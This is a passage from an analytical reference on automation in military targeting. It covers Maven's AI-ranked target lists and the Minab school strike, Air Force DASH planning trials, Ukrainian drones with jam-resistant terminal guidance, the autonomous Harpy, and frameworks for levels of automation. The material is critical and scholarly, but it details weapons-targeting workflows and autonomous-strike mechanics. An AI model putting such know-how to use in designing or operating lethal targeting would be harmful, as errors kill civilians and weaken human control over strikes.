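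According to press reports, a preliminary US inquiry found in March that American forces were responsible for the Minab school strike, but the United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. Lawmakers demanded the full findings in July, as Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. By September the report had been nearly complete for months. In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that Hegseth's advisers had told staff it would not be released until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. The Pentagon had still given no cause for the strike by 22 November, according to *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), in which the Russian regional news site 72news.ru summarised an article in The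 Atlantic.

In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target, that this went beyond negligence, and that there were reasonable grounds to call the Minab school strike a war crime. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that the White House responded that the UN Human Rights Council had accomplished nothing for human rights and that only Iran had committed war crimes. The mission's finding about verification would apply whether a person or a computer had put the school on the target list.

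### Commanders' decisions and a targeter's clicks

Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the US campaign as head of Central Command, confirmed that his forces used AI to sift through data. He said the tools did in seconds what had taken hours or days. In a statement broadcast by Democracy Now!, he also said that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot".

Manson describes an army artillery targeter working at a step before that decision. He was sceptical of Maven at first but came to trust it, and found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets appeared on his screen. He could see little of why the software had chosen them. Manson does not say that he was approving strikes, and his clicks probably only moved each target to the next step, so her story is consistent with Cooper's statement.

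Together, however, they make a rather poor safeguard, because the commander may believe that the check happened earlier while the targeter may believe that it will happen later. US doctrine puts analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and launch crews into the same process, and each could likewise assume that the check happens at another stage.

One man's habit doesn't show how common this is, and he may have learned from experience that nearly every suggestion was right. If the army plants known mistakes in Maven's lists to test its targeters, it should include out-of-date entries, such as a barracks that has become a clinic. The army would learn little about the kind of error behind the Minab strike from a test with objects that the software had misread.

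Retired Air Force Lieutenant General David Deptula, who planned the air campaign of the 1991 Gulf War, distinguishes between AI that supports the targeting process and AI that controls it, which Task & Purpose quotes him as calling "the critical distinction". This distinction is clear enough when a weapon fires by itself, but it is harder to apply to Maven because the same ranked list supports a commander who has time to question it and largely determines the choice of one who doesn't. Witnesses made a similar point to Congress in September 2026, saying that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

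Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was about the final step, fully automated strikes, which would put the decision stage at level 7 or above. Meanwhile, the company's model, Claude, reportedly helped to rank targets for strikes that people approved. Iran's envoy told the UN Security Council on 24 November that US forces had used Maven and Claude on the first day of the war to identify and prioritise targets and to provide coordinates, according to Tehran Times' *The Silicon Valley kill chain* (2026). Iran is a party to the war, and its envoy was citing published reports. But Manson also names Claude as one of the models in Maven, so the general claim doesn't depend on Iran's account. None of these accounts shows what Claude did with any particular target, including the school.

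A ban on fully automated strikes would not affect such a ranking, because a person still approves each attack. There is a reasonable case for a rule about this final step, since the approver can refuse, and a company can describe and enforce such a rule more easily than one about how carefully officers read a list. But the rule protects civilians only to the extent that the approver has the time and evidence to refuse a bad target, and the company that supplies the model has little control over either.

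### Stage profiles

These ratings are original to this reference and use the usual cut-offs. They cover two versions of Maven because the system changed so much between Somalia and Iran.

| Stage | Project Maven, 2017 to 2019 | Maven Smart System, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition (sensing) | Moderate: software marked objects in drone video, and screeners could still see the whole picture | High: software drew on more than 150 feeds, far more than anyone could watch, and brought up selected items as potential targets |
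| Information analysis (assessment) | Moderate: software named broad classes such as "person" and "vehicle", and people judged who they were | High: software identified objects, marked them as friendly or hostile and combined the sources into one account |
| Decision selection (decision) | Low, level 1: people chose the targets | Moderate, level 4: software proposed targets and weapons, and people approved them |
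| Action implementation (weapon release) | Low: people carried out the strikes | Low: software relayed orders and crews launched the weapons; a Tomahawk then steers itself, which is a property of the missile and not of Maven |

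## Planning tools that propose courses of action

Maven proposes targets and a weapon for each, but a commander also has to decide which units in an operation go where, in what order and with what support. A plan for this is called a course of action. Software can now draft one in under a minute, and since 2025 the US Air Force has compared the software's drafts with those of human crews. A person still chooses the plan, but may choose from a list that software has written and ranked.

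### How a staff arrives at a plan

*Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) draws on US Army manuals to describe the normal planning procedure. The staff works out what its orders require, develops several plans and war-games each one against the enemy's probable actions. The commander then selects a plan. Throughout, intelligence staff study the terrain, the weather and the enemy, and a wrong estimate of any of these can spoil every plan based on it.

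In one example, a battalion has to take a hill and a road. Two enemy companies and a platoon hold the ground in front of it, and most of another company is behind them. The ridges run across the battalion's path and favour the defenders, while the road runs towards the objective and lets vehicles move quickly. One plan might send the main force up the road, and another might send infantry over the ridges at night.

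Software can help at each step.

| Step | What software can do | Stage and level |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the orders and the situation | Extract tasks from the orders; map the enemy | Analysis |
| Develop plans | List the feasible plans | Decision, level 2 |
| Compare plans | Score them and keep only the best few | Decision, level 3 |
| Choose | Recommend one | Decision, level 4 |

The ten levels do not include a separate level for a list that ranks all the plans without removing any. Such a list counts as level 2, but a commander in a hurry may treat the first plan as a recommendation, as participants in the battlefield experiment seem to have done.

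### The DASH experiments

The Air Force runs experiments called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In each two-week event in Las Vegas, software teams write tools for air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a battle. The battle managers try the tools in simulated combat. According to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025), the Air Force divides command and control into 52 choices, and each sprint focuses on one.

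The first sprint, in April 2025, was about what can be done with an object on the map, such as attacking, rescuing or resupplying it. Four company teams and a military team wrote software for American and Canadian battle managers, who worked through one scenario without the tools and then a similar one with them. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), an Air Force account, reports that decisions were seven times faster with the tools. Because the unaided run came first, practice may explain some of the improvement.

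The second sprint, in July 2025, covered choosing a weapon for a known target, and the third covered entire courses of action. Six companies and one military team took part in each. In May 2026 a larger experiment, MASH, linked the three tasks.

| Experiment | People without the tools | Software, or people using it | Share of workable proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Times not published | Seven times faster; three times as many valid solutions | Errors about as common as people's |
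| DASH 2, July 2025 | About 16 minutes; 3 options | About 8 seconds; 10 options | About 70% for one tool; errors about as common as people's overall |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | About 19 minutes | Under 1 minute | 97% for the best tool; 48% for people |
| MASH, May 2026 | 50 to 60 minutes per task, by one captain's account | Five or six tasks in the same time | Not published |

The DASH 2 times and numbers of options in the table come from Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer involved in the project, whom The War Zone interviewed for *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. The 70% and the comparison of errors come from Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the project. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the machines were sixteen times faster and produced thirty times as many solutions. By Claude's figures, the machines were 120 times faster (eight seconds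 against 16 minutes) and produced about three times as many options (ten against three). The two officers may have been comparing different things, perhaps the software alone in one case and people using it in the other.

General Claude also said that some of the software's proposals would not have worked, such as using an infrared-guided weapon against a target under cloud. He expected that, for the foreseeable future, a person would have to check the options.

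### What the 97% measures

In DASH 3, American, Canadian and British operators faced problems such as planning an airstrike or protecting a disabled warship drifting at sea. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that 97% of the best tool's plans were "viable and tactically valid", compared with 48% of the plans people made.

Ohlund listed several reasons for caution in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). Most of the operators had trained for air operations, and the organisers deliberately gave them unfamiliar problems involving ships, satellites and electronic warfare. The operators had one hour, about 20 pages of background reading and unclassified stand-ins for the data they normally use. The company with the best tool had reformatted the spreadsheets and translated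 the written guidance so its software could use them. Its 97% therefore reflects a good deal of human preparation as well as the software.

The comparison is also between the best of seven tools and people in general. The Air Force has not published the scores of the other six tools or of the best human crew. DASH 3 also did not show whether the software could now avoid mistakes like the one with the cloud, because the simulation could not fully represent weather. The organisers introduced weather by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed.

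Still, more than half of the plans people wrote under pressure were unworkable. A real crisis may well be unfamiliar and rushed too, so the result is a good reason to worry about human planning, even if the experiment exaggerates the software's advantage.

The Air Force ran the experiments, measured the results and announced them. Its 711th Human Performance Wing collected data on performance and workload in DASH 2, according to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). The companies remain anonymous. The Air Force's account of DASH 3 omits the number of operators and plans, the definition of "viable", the identity of the judges and whether they knew which plans came from software. The date of DASH 3 is also uncertain, since official photographs are from September but the trade association AFCEA puts the event in December.

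The 2026 experiments have added little evidence on quality. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that analysis of the MASH data was continuing (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, 2026). Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes another sprint, held in July, in which a Space Force officer led the crew and Air Force software tracked each run in real time, but it gives no figures for speed, number of options or workable plans.

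### From an order to a recommendation

The companies' methods are secret, but Park and colleagues published a design for a planning system and explained what each part would do. They have not tested it.

A language model first reads the order from higher headquarters and extracts the assigned tasks, the purpose and the constraints, such as a river across the route. The senior commanders' aims enter at this step. The model also works out the implied tasks, which the order does not state, such as securing a road to reach a hill. The commander normally identifies these by judgement, so the software would already be supplying part of the aim.

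Other models combine images, speech, text and sensor readings into a map of enemy units. A generative model uses the terrain and the enemy's doctrine to estimate where undetected units are, for example by placing artillery behind high ground. The map shows detected units in solid lines and estimated ones in dashed lines, so a commander can tell them apart.

The software then generates friendly plans from the known routes, forces and enemy positions. Park and colleagues think current AI can produce every possible plan from such data. That claim seems too strong, because the plans can only contain moves that the system can represent. If nobody has included waiting a day or negotiating a withdrawal among those moves, neither will appear in the plans.

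Next, a simulated battle tests each plan against the most likely enemy plan. The simulation's model would be trained on plans judged best in earlier tactical discussions, doctrine and combat history, so old preferences would influence the new scores. A plan that works well against the likely enemy move but fails disastrously against a rarer one could still rank first.

Finally, the system compares the plans on criteria such as chance of success, expected damage and reliability, and recommends one. The commander sees the reasons and decides, which is level 4. Park and colleagues do not name harm to civilians among the criteria, although hospitals and cultural sites appear in their earlier study of the ground.

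They give no formula for combining the criteria, but any system that recommends a single plan needs some rule for doing so. An invented rule shows how much depends on it:

score = chance of success − w × expected losses

Both quantities are percentages, and w is the number of percentage points of success the planner would give up to avoid one percentage point of losses.

| Plan | Chance of success | Expected losses | Score, w = 0.5 | Score, w = 1 | Score, w = 3 |
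|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack up the road | 80% | 25% | **67.5** | 55 | 5 |
| Cross the ridges at night | 70% | 10% | 65 | **60** | 40 |
| Shell the hill for a day first | 60% | 5% | 57.5 | 55 | **45** |

Each plan ranks first under one of the three weights, even though the predictions stay the same. A commander who sets w expresses an aim, which the software then applies. If a programmer set w months earlier and the commander sees only the ranking, the programmer has already decided how many soldiers it is acceptable to lose for the hill.

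### Whether a longer menu widens the choice

Ohlund compares the software to a staff officer who prepares options for a general, and wants it to offer commanders the best possible "menu of decisions". The comparison has some merit. Commanders have always chosen from options that other people prepared, and a tired staff may offer only three plans, all of a familiar kind. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger, who took part in DASH 2, said that when he needed sensors on something he automatically thought of a reconnaissance aircraft. A space asset might do the job better without endangering an aircrew.

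Software also makes it easier to ask for new plans. A general who dislikes all three plans may hesitate to make an exhausted staff work another night, but a tool can produce a new list for a different aim in under a minute. A commander who uses it this way could have more authority in practice than one with a human staff.

But more plans do not guarantee a wider choice. In DASH 2, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. With three minutes for each problem, a battle manager would have about 0.6 seconds per solution, so the ranking would in effect determine which solutions the manager considered. Many of the 300 may also be small variations on the same attack.

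In MASH, an early choice by one planning tool can limit what the later tools propose. Henley (2026), in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, describes three linked tools: the first recommends actions against a target, the second ranks the means of carrying them out, and the third builds full plans around the ranked pairs of actions and means. If the first tool leaves out "escort it away", no later plan will include an escort. In DASH 1, the Air Force defined this first task as finding actions that are possible, permissible and desirable. Judging what is desirable is a large part of a commander's job, and here it happens before the commander sees any plan.

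Members of a human staff can at least disagree with one another. CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* argues for smaller staffs supported by AI, because large ones are slow and vulnerable to attack. Smaller staffs may be more likely to survive, but they would have fewer people able to write a rival plan. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, warns against relying too much on numerical measures. A score includes only what someone has quantified, and an experienced officer may object to a plan for reasons that no one has quantified.

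DASH measured speed, quantity and validity, but a tool could do well on all three whether it widened the commander's choice or effectively settled it in advance. To test where authority lay, an experiment could show several commanders the same plans in different orders. If they mostly picked whichever plan came first, the tool's scoring would in effect determine the choice, whereas picking the same plan wherever it was listed would suggest they were using their own judgement. Finding what the generator had left out would take a second test, in which a separate staff wrote its own plans before seeing the software's list and the experimenters counted the good plans that appeared on only one of the two lists.

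The experimenters could also change the commander's aim, for instance by asking for fewer losses even if that meant a day's delay. If the same plan still ranks first under every aim, the commander's instructions probably have little effect on how the tool scores plans.

### Permissions by type of use

*A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (Braga, Barbieri and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for the Brazilian armed forces, also untested, in which a coordinating AI agent divides a request among specialised agents. The type of use determines what the agents may see and do.

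| Type of use | Information available | What the agent may do | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative | Non-sensitive logistics, financial and maintenance data | Search and combine data with greater freedom; write reports | Officials; nothing the agent does directly affects operational systems |
| Strategic | Consolidated intelligence and high-level planning data | Produce analyses and scenarios | Generals and the Ministry of Defence |
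| Operational | Command data for a whole theatre of war | Propose courses of action | The operational commander |
| Tactical | Sensor data from one unit or platform, possibly in real time | Give immediate alerts and suggestions | People, who directly control anything that affects weapons |

The agent has the most freedom where a mistake is least likely to kill anyone immediately. When it proposes countermeasures, it may only suggest and rank them, which keeps it at level 4 or below. It must also show the evidence behind each recommendation and use criteria set by the command when it ranks targets or tasks. Under that last rule, the commander would set the weight w.

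These permissions are fairly easy to check, because a log can record which databases an agent opened and whether a person approved an action. They are less useful for controlling how one agent's output affects the plans the commander sees. Suppose an administrative agent wrongly reports that a helicopter squadron has no spare parts. The operational agent reads the report and leaves out every plan that needs helicopters. Neither agent has exceeded its permissions, but the commander never sees what may have been the best plan.

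Braga and colleagues suggest measuring how often people override the agent and how long they take to approve its recommendations. These measures would be a good start, but a low override rate could mean either excellent advice or a passive commander. Braga and colleagues also suggest judging the recommendations against experts' plans. A good plan that none of the experts had thought of would then count as a mistake, even though a tool that offers more options should provide such plans.

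### Stage profiles

The ratings are this reference's own. They cover the linked tools in MASH and the system that Park and colleagues propose, which is rated as if it had been built as described. MASH gets a low rating for the decision stage, even though software drafted the plans, because the ten levels measure how far the machine narrows the options, regardless of whether a person or software came up with them.

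| Stage | MASH tools, May 2026 | Park and colleagues' design |
|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition (sensing) | Low: the simulation supplied the data | Moderate: software combines surveillance feeds on one map and marks which units it has detected |
| Information analysis (assessment) | High: software identified and categorised objects | High: software interprets the order, estimates where hidden units are and predicts the enemy's plan |
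| Decision selection (decision) | Low, level 2 or 3: software ranked the means and drafted several plans, and people chose | Moderate, level 4: software recommends one plan and the commander decides |
| Action implementation (weapon release) | Low: the tools only planned, and fired nothing | Low: the design covers planning, and people carry out the plan |

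## Drones and missiles that complete an attack alone

The planning tools in MASH drafted whole plans but did not fire weapons. Many Ukrainian attack drones instead automate the end of the attack. A pilot finds and chooses the target, and software then steers the drone for the last few hundred metres. The Israeli Harpy also finishes its attack alone, but it can first search an area for hours and pick a target that nobody has individually approved.

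The two weapons behave almost identically in the last ten seconds, since each dives at its target with nobody steering. They differ in who found the target, who identified it and who chose it.

### From the pilot's mark to the strike

Ukraine's most common home-built attack drone is a small first-person-view (FPV) quadcopter, which a pilot steers using live video from its camera. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* explains why many of the drone's attacks fail near the end. Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that cut the radio link within about 200 to 300 metres. Hills and buildings can also block the signal, and the video may lag by two or three seconds, which makes a moving vehicle very hard to hit.

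Terminal guidance is software that takes over the steering for this last stretch. With VGI-9, a widely used system, an attack goes as follows:

1. Before the mission, the pilot enters a PIN code to activate the targeting function, so an enemy who captures the drone can't use it.
2. The pilot flies towards the target area. If jamming starts on the way, a cruise mode holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it has passed through.
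3. The pilot searches the ground, with an enlarged picture in the corner of the screen, and confirms a target by eye.
4. The pilot locks on, and the software starts to steer. While the link lasts, the pilot can still nudge the drone, for example towards the thinner armour on a tank.
5. A jammer near the target cuts the link. The drone keeps tracking the target through its own camera and flies into it.

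A similar module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law costs about $50 to $100. When the pilot flips a switch, a red square appears around the target. One algorithm then tracks the target, another flies the drone, and a neural network keeps redrawing the target's outline. According to UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming*, the company's TFL-1 module covers the final 400 to 500 metres of the flight.

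The pilot has to lock on to the target before the jammer cuts the video. A stronger jammer cuts the video further from the target, so the pilot has to choose while the target looks smaller on the screen, and more time passes between the choice and the strike.

### How often the drones hit

CSIS, drawing on interviews with Ukrainian officials and manufacturers, reports that autonomous navigation raises the hit rate from about 10–20% to 70–80%. It calls this a three- to fourfold gain, although the midpoints of the two ranges imply a fivefold one. Highly skilled pilots already hit 30–50% of the time, according to the same study, so they would gain much less than beginners. A 2024 Reuters report in The Christian Science Monitor gave similar figures for manual attacks and quoted an official who predicted a hit rate of about 80% with AI.

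Raising the hit rate from 12% to 75% would cut the number of drones a unit needs for each hit from about eight to one or two. CSIS similarly reports that one or two drones can now do the work of eight or nine.

In September 2026, Ukraine's defence ministry and Brave1, a government-backed defence technology cluster, gave drones from seven companies the same test, which Censor.NET describes in *Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones*. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it while the pilot's hands were off the controls. Six companies passed by hitting the vehicle at least twice in three attempts.

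A module that hits with probability p passes such a test with probability 3p² − 2p³, so one that hits half the time would pass half the time. We would expect six passes in seven from modules that hit about 76% of the time, which fits CSIS's range, but seven companies are too few to estimate the figure precisely. The published scenario also includes no jamming or decoys.

The combat record of the HX-2, a drone from the German company Helsing, is weak evidence that terminal guidance does much worse in combat than in trials. Militarnyi reports that the drone hit its target in five of 14 cases, according to a Ukrainian document, while Helsing claims a rate close to 100% in military trials. But Kyiv Post, citing a German defence ministry presentation that Bloomberg had seen, reports that the drones arrived without the AI components for terminal guidance. Fourteen attacks are also a small sample,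 and Helsing told DW that too few HX-2s had flown at the front for a fundamental assessment.

| Evidence | Without terminal guidance | With terminal guidance |
|---|---|---|
| The Christian Science Monitor, 2024 | 30–50% for most units; as low as 10% for new pilots | About 80%, a prediction |
| CSIS, 2025 | 10–20% | 70–80% |
| Ministry and Brave1 test, September 2026 | – | Six of seven companies hit at least twice in three attempts |
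| HX-2 in combat | 36% (5 of 14), if the AI components were missing | – |

A hit in these figures means that the drone reached what the pilot had marked. CSIS says operators expect a "reasonable impact radius", so a drone aimed at a tank will probably hit it, but perhaps not at a vulnerable point. The hit rate also does not measure whether the pilot marked the right target, so a drone that hit a farmer's truck marked by mistake would presumably count as a success.

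### Camouflage, decoys and lost tracks

Both armies put out inflatable tanks and false artillery. If a decoy fools the pilot, terminal guidance will steer the drone into the decoy. CSIS says recognition software can spot decoys and camouflage that a person would miss, but it also lists decoys and camouflage among the main things that confuse the software. Developers have to keep retraining the software as the enemy changes its methods of deception. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* likewise found in 2025 that such drones relied on a person to identify targets and to retrain the model for new or complex surroundings.

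The tracker can also lose a target that the pilot chose correctly. A tank may drive under a camouflage net or into trees, and fog, snow or darkness can blur its outline. If the link is already down, the pilot can't mark the tank again, so some systems search for a lost target themselves. UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* describes this as automatic reacquisition.

Reacquisition can cause a weapon that would have missed to hit the wrong target. Suppose the marked van passes behind a barn and a similar van comes out on the other side. The software may match the second van to the stored image and attack it. If Hawley is right about the F/A-18 in 2003, the Patriot interceptor made a similar error when it searched for a missile and found Lieutenant White's aircraft.

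The software may change the pilot's choice of target while the pilot is making it. In *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Hunder, 2025), a pilot with the call sign Mex explains that his system has learned to recognise cars and motorcycles, and moves an inaccurate target mark onto the nearby vehicle. (He gives the error as two to three kilometres, but probably meant metres.) This is useful when the pilot's thumb slips, but if an army truck and an ambulance are side by side, the system could move the mark to the wrong one.

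### Weapons that search for a target

Israel developed the Harpy in the 1980s and 1990s to destroy air-defence radars. It is a loitering munition, an aircraft that circles over an area and then crashes into a target. IAI's *HARPY* (2025), the manufacturer's brochure, calls it "fully autonomous". Palladyne AI's *HARPY* adds that a crew can launch it without knowing where the target is.

*Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) describes how the Harpy, a loitering munition, attacks radars. Before launch, the crew sets the area to search and the frequency bands to listen for. The Harpy flies to that area and can stay in the air for up to nine hours. When it detects a matching radar signal, it homes in on the source without direct human supervision. If the radar switches off, the Harpy can break off the attack and resume circling.

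Bode and Watts caution that outsiders cannot verify whether armed forces have used the Harpy in this autonomous mode. A later version also has a datalink that lets people designate targets. The description therefore covers what the weapon can do, which may be more than its users have allowed it to do.

IAI's later Harop looks much like the Harpy from the ground, but it carries a camera and sends video to an operator. The operator picks the target, orders the attack and can call it off, for example if a civilian appears. The smaller Mini Harpy has both a radar seeker and a camera, and IAI's *MINI HARPY* (2025) advertises "automatic search and engagement" of fixed and moving targets of all types. The term "loitering munition" therefore doesn't specify whether a person or the weapon chooses the target.

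### A choice of target and a choice of area

Suppose an FPV pilot sees two trucks and marks the one on the left. If he had marked the other, the drone would have hit that one instead. He therefore effectively chooses which truck the drone attacks, even though software does all the steering at the end of the flight.

A Harpy crew also affects the outcome by setting the area, time and frequency band of the search. But if two matching radars are in the area, the crew does not choose which one the Harpy attacks. That may depend on which radar switches on first. The crew has decided that any radar of that type, in that place and during those hours, is an acceptable target, much as the commander in the invented example set one threshold for a whole list.

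This can still be a well-informed decision. If the crew knows that a single enemy radar is on a hill and limits the search to that hill for twenty minutes, its choice is nearly as specific as the pilot's. Bode and Watts cite the argument that a larger area and a longer search both reduce control, and a simple model shows how quickly. Let r be the average number of unwanted signals that match the Harpy's settings, per hour and per 100 square kilometres. If they appear at random, the chance of at least one during the search is

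1 − e^(−r × A × T)

where A is the area in hundreds of square kilometres and T the time in hours. With an invented r of 0.02, a one-hour search of 100 square kilometres has a 2% chance of meeting an unwanted signal. A nine-hour search of the same area has a 16% chance, and a nine-hour search of 400 square kilometres 51%. The weapon and its target type are the same each time.

The Harpy's narrow target type keeps r low because few civilian objects emit the signal of an air-defence radar, whereas many civilian vehicles look like military ones. But the signal doesn't show what is next to the radar, and the Harpy has no camera to see it. If both armies use the same model of radar, the signal also may not show whose it is.

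An FPV pilot who picks a specific target shortly before the strike can still choose badly, since the pilot may be under fire and watching grainy, delayed video. CSIS reports that people can learn to operate drones with autonomous features in thirty minutes to a day. Training is this short because the software steers, but operators still have to tell soldiers from civilians, and using the lock-on function doesn't train them to do that.

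### The scene after the last look

The pilot approves the attack based on how the street looks at the moment of the lock, but the street can change before the drone arrives. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers 500 metres in 18 seconds. In that time a person can walk about 25 metres, far enough to come out of a house and reach the truck.

The delay is longer when the target is driving away. VGI-9's makers say it can strike vehicles travelling at up to 80 kilometres an hour. The drone gains on a truck at that speed by only 20 kilometres an hour, so it needs 90 seconds to close the same 500 metres. By then the truck has gone another two kilometres and may be in a village.

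Armies have long accepted that artillery crews can't recall a shell. A drone that can't be recalled differs from a shell because it follows its target. If a truck drives into a village after the attack begins, a shell still lands on the empty road where the crew aimed it, but a drone follows the truck into the village. A pilot who approves an attack on a moving target therefore also approves a strike in a place he hasn't seen.

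A pilot with a working link could intervene, but armies buy terminal guidance for attacks in which jamming cuts that link. Engineers could instead program the drone to abandon its attack after a set time or distance without contact. An enemy could then stop every attack by jamming for long enough, so an army at war would be tempted to set a long limit. The Harpy can break off if the radar goes silent, but this doesn't help if a school bus stops beside a radar that is still transmitting.

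Manual drones are dangerous to bystanders too. One that loses its link may fall with its explosives wherever it is, and eight attempts leave more wreckage around a target than one. Terminal guidance could well reduce that harm overall, even though it removes the pilot's chance to call off the attack in the last seconds. The loss of that chance is a much stronger objection to a Harpy on a long search, because its crew may have made their last decision nine hours earlier and may never have seen the target.

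### When the marked-target drone starts to search

In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI-enhanced autonomy, about 0.5% of the nearly two million drones it contracted for that year. A defence source cited by Janes (2026) said that by 2 September 2026 Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in three months, and that most of their strikes relied on AI guidance and targeting. The Hornet has a range of over 200 kilometres, and its optical system can detect, track and engage targets by itself rather than only follow a target a pilot has marked. Janes' figures don't show how many of the targets a person had chosen first.

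An expert interviewed by UNN describes an intermediate arrangement in which the operator guides the drone to the target's area, and the drone then searches for and identifies the target without contact with the operator. He warns that an error on a long flight could endanger civilians or friendly troops. ZIR, another Ukrainian company, is developing drones that would find and attack targets within a zone uploaded before the flight. According to CSIS, the company's software can already identify civilian cars and minivans, among other types of object. This could help a drone avoid them if it classifies them correctly.

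Interceptors that hunt other drones are also becoming more automated. Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* (2026) reports the defence minister's announcement that an interceptor had destroyed a Russian Shahed attack drone with 95% of the engagement automated. The operator's remaining click could matter more than all the automated steps if he uses it to judge what the object is, but it would hardly matter if he always presses it. A mistaken attack on a Shahed-like object would usually kill nobody on board, but the crews of the Tornado and the F/A-18 died because a system mistook their aircraft for something unmanned.

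The US definition of an autonomous weapon covers systems that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The Harpy meets this definition, but a drone that attacks only the targets a pilot has marked does not. A software update could change whether the same airframe qualifies.

### Stage profiles

These ratings are this reference's own and use the usual cut-offs. The FPV column describes a basic system such as VGI-9, in which the pilot finds the target. The Harpy column describes the autonomous mode its maker advertises.

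| Stage | FPV drone with terminal guidance | Harpy in autonomous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition (sensing) | Low: the pilot steers the camera and searches | High: the weapon searches the area and responds only to signals in the chosen bands |
| Information analysis (assessment) | Low: the pilot identifies the target; higher if the software recognises vehicles and moves the mark | High: the weapon identifies a signal as the chosen type of radar |
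| Decision selection (decision) | Low, level 1: the pilot chooses the target and orders the attack | High, level 7 or above, depending on whether it reports the attack: the weapon selects a radar within limits set by the crew |
| Action implementation (weapon release) | High once the link is cut; moderate while the pilot can still correct the course | High: the weapon completes the attack with no further human input |

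## Schemes that turn levels and stages into rules

A rule for a weapon like the Harpy has to specify which functions a person must keep and how much of each. Engineers, campaigners and philosophers have used levels and stages of automation to write such rules. Some of their schemes are meant to guide the people who design or fly the machines, and others are for diplomats.

### Authority granted before take-off

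PACT, the British scheme in which a fighter pilot sets the computer's authority for each task before take-off, has six levels.

| PACT level | What the computer may do | Nearest of the ten levels (2000 list) |
|---|---|---|
| Commanded | Nothing; the pilot has full authority | 1 |
| At call | Advise if the pilot asks | 2 to 4 |
| Advisory | Advise without being asked | 2 to 4 |
| In support | Advise, and act if the pilot authorises it | 5 |
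| Direct support | Act unless the pilot revokes the action | 6 |
| Automatic | Act alone | 7 or above |

On a hypothetical flight, a pilot might set fuel transfer to "automatic", decoy flares to "direct support" and missile launch to "in support". Flares can have a higher level than missiles because an incoming missile leaves little time to respond and wasting a flare does little harm. PACT levels set what triggers each action, which is part of the decision and action stages.

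The choice between "in support" and "direct support" matters most for weapons. Ruff, Narayanan and Draper compared these two arrangements in 2002, in an experiment described by Kennedy (2005) in *A Human-Automation Interface Model to Guide Automation Design of System Functions*. Participants controlled several drones in a search for targets, either by hand, with a computer that acted if they consented, or with one that acted unless they vetoed it. The computer's advice was sometimes wrong. Participants performed clearly better with the consent arrangement than with either alternative. They also understood the situation better, and their workload stayed manageable with two or four drones. Ruff and colleagues thought the veto arrangement removed people from the decision and made it harder for them to step in when necessary. The experiment tested drone control rather than a fighter cockpit,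 but the result is a good reason to keep missile launch at "in support".

PACT does much less to control how the aircraft recognises when it may act. Suppose a pilot sets attacks on enemy radars to "direct support", and the warning receiver then misidentifies a friendly radar as an enemy one. The computer would prepare an attack on the friendly radar, in line with the pilot's instructions. In 2003, an F-16 pilot made the same mistake himself and fired on a Patriot battery. Under "direct support", a pilot could allow such an attack by being too busy to object.

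The pilot could set a separate level for identification, but a veto is of little use there, because the pilot needs some reason to think the label "enemy radar" is wrong before revoking it, and PACT does not supply one. The pilot must also remember which level applies to which task. The Patriot tactical director who may have launched two missiles by accident had far fewer settings to remember, yet he had apparently lost track of the mode his batteries were in.

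### Ten levels for every stage

Joshua Kennedy, a civilian at the US Army Research Laboratory, developed his method in a master's thesis, and it never became Army policy. The Army was planning eight types of armoured vehicle and required seven of them to work with a crew of two. Existing vehicles typically had crews of three or four, and smaller crews would save a great deal of money. Engineers promised that automation would do the missing soldiers' work, but they planned to automate whatever was technically feasible. Kennedy expected this to leave the crew with a jumble of tasks and the extra job of supervising the machines, much as Hawley found in Patriot.

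Kennedy's method starts with a function, such as defending the vehicle against a nearby threat, and breaks it into tasks. The designer sorts the tasks by stage, chooses a level of automation for each from past research and soldiers' experience, and then simulates the crew's workload. Kennedy used five stages, adding one for developing options between analysis and decision. He also described all ten levels at every stage, for fifty descriptions in total.

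These descriptions fill a gap in the 2000 paper, which defined levels only for the decision stage. "Analysis level 7" now means that the software interprets the data and shows the operator all the results. Acquisition changes from highlighting data to filtering it between levels 5 and 6, so a rule against filtering could cap acquisition at level 5.

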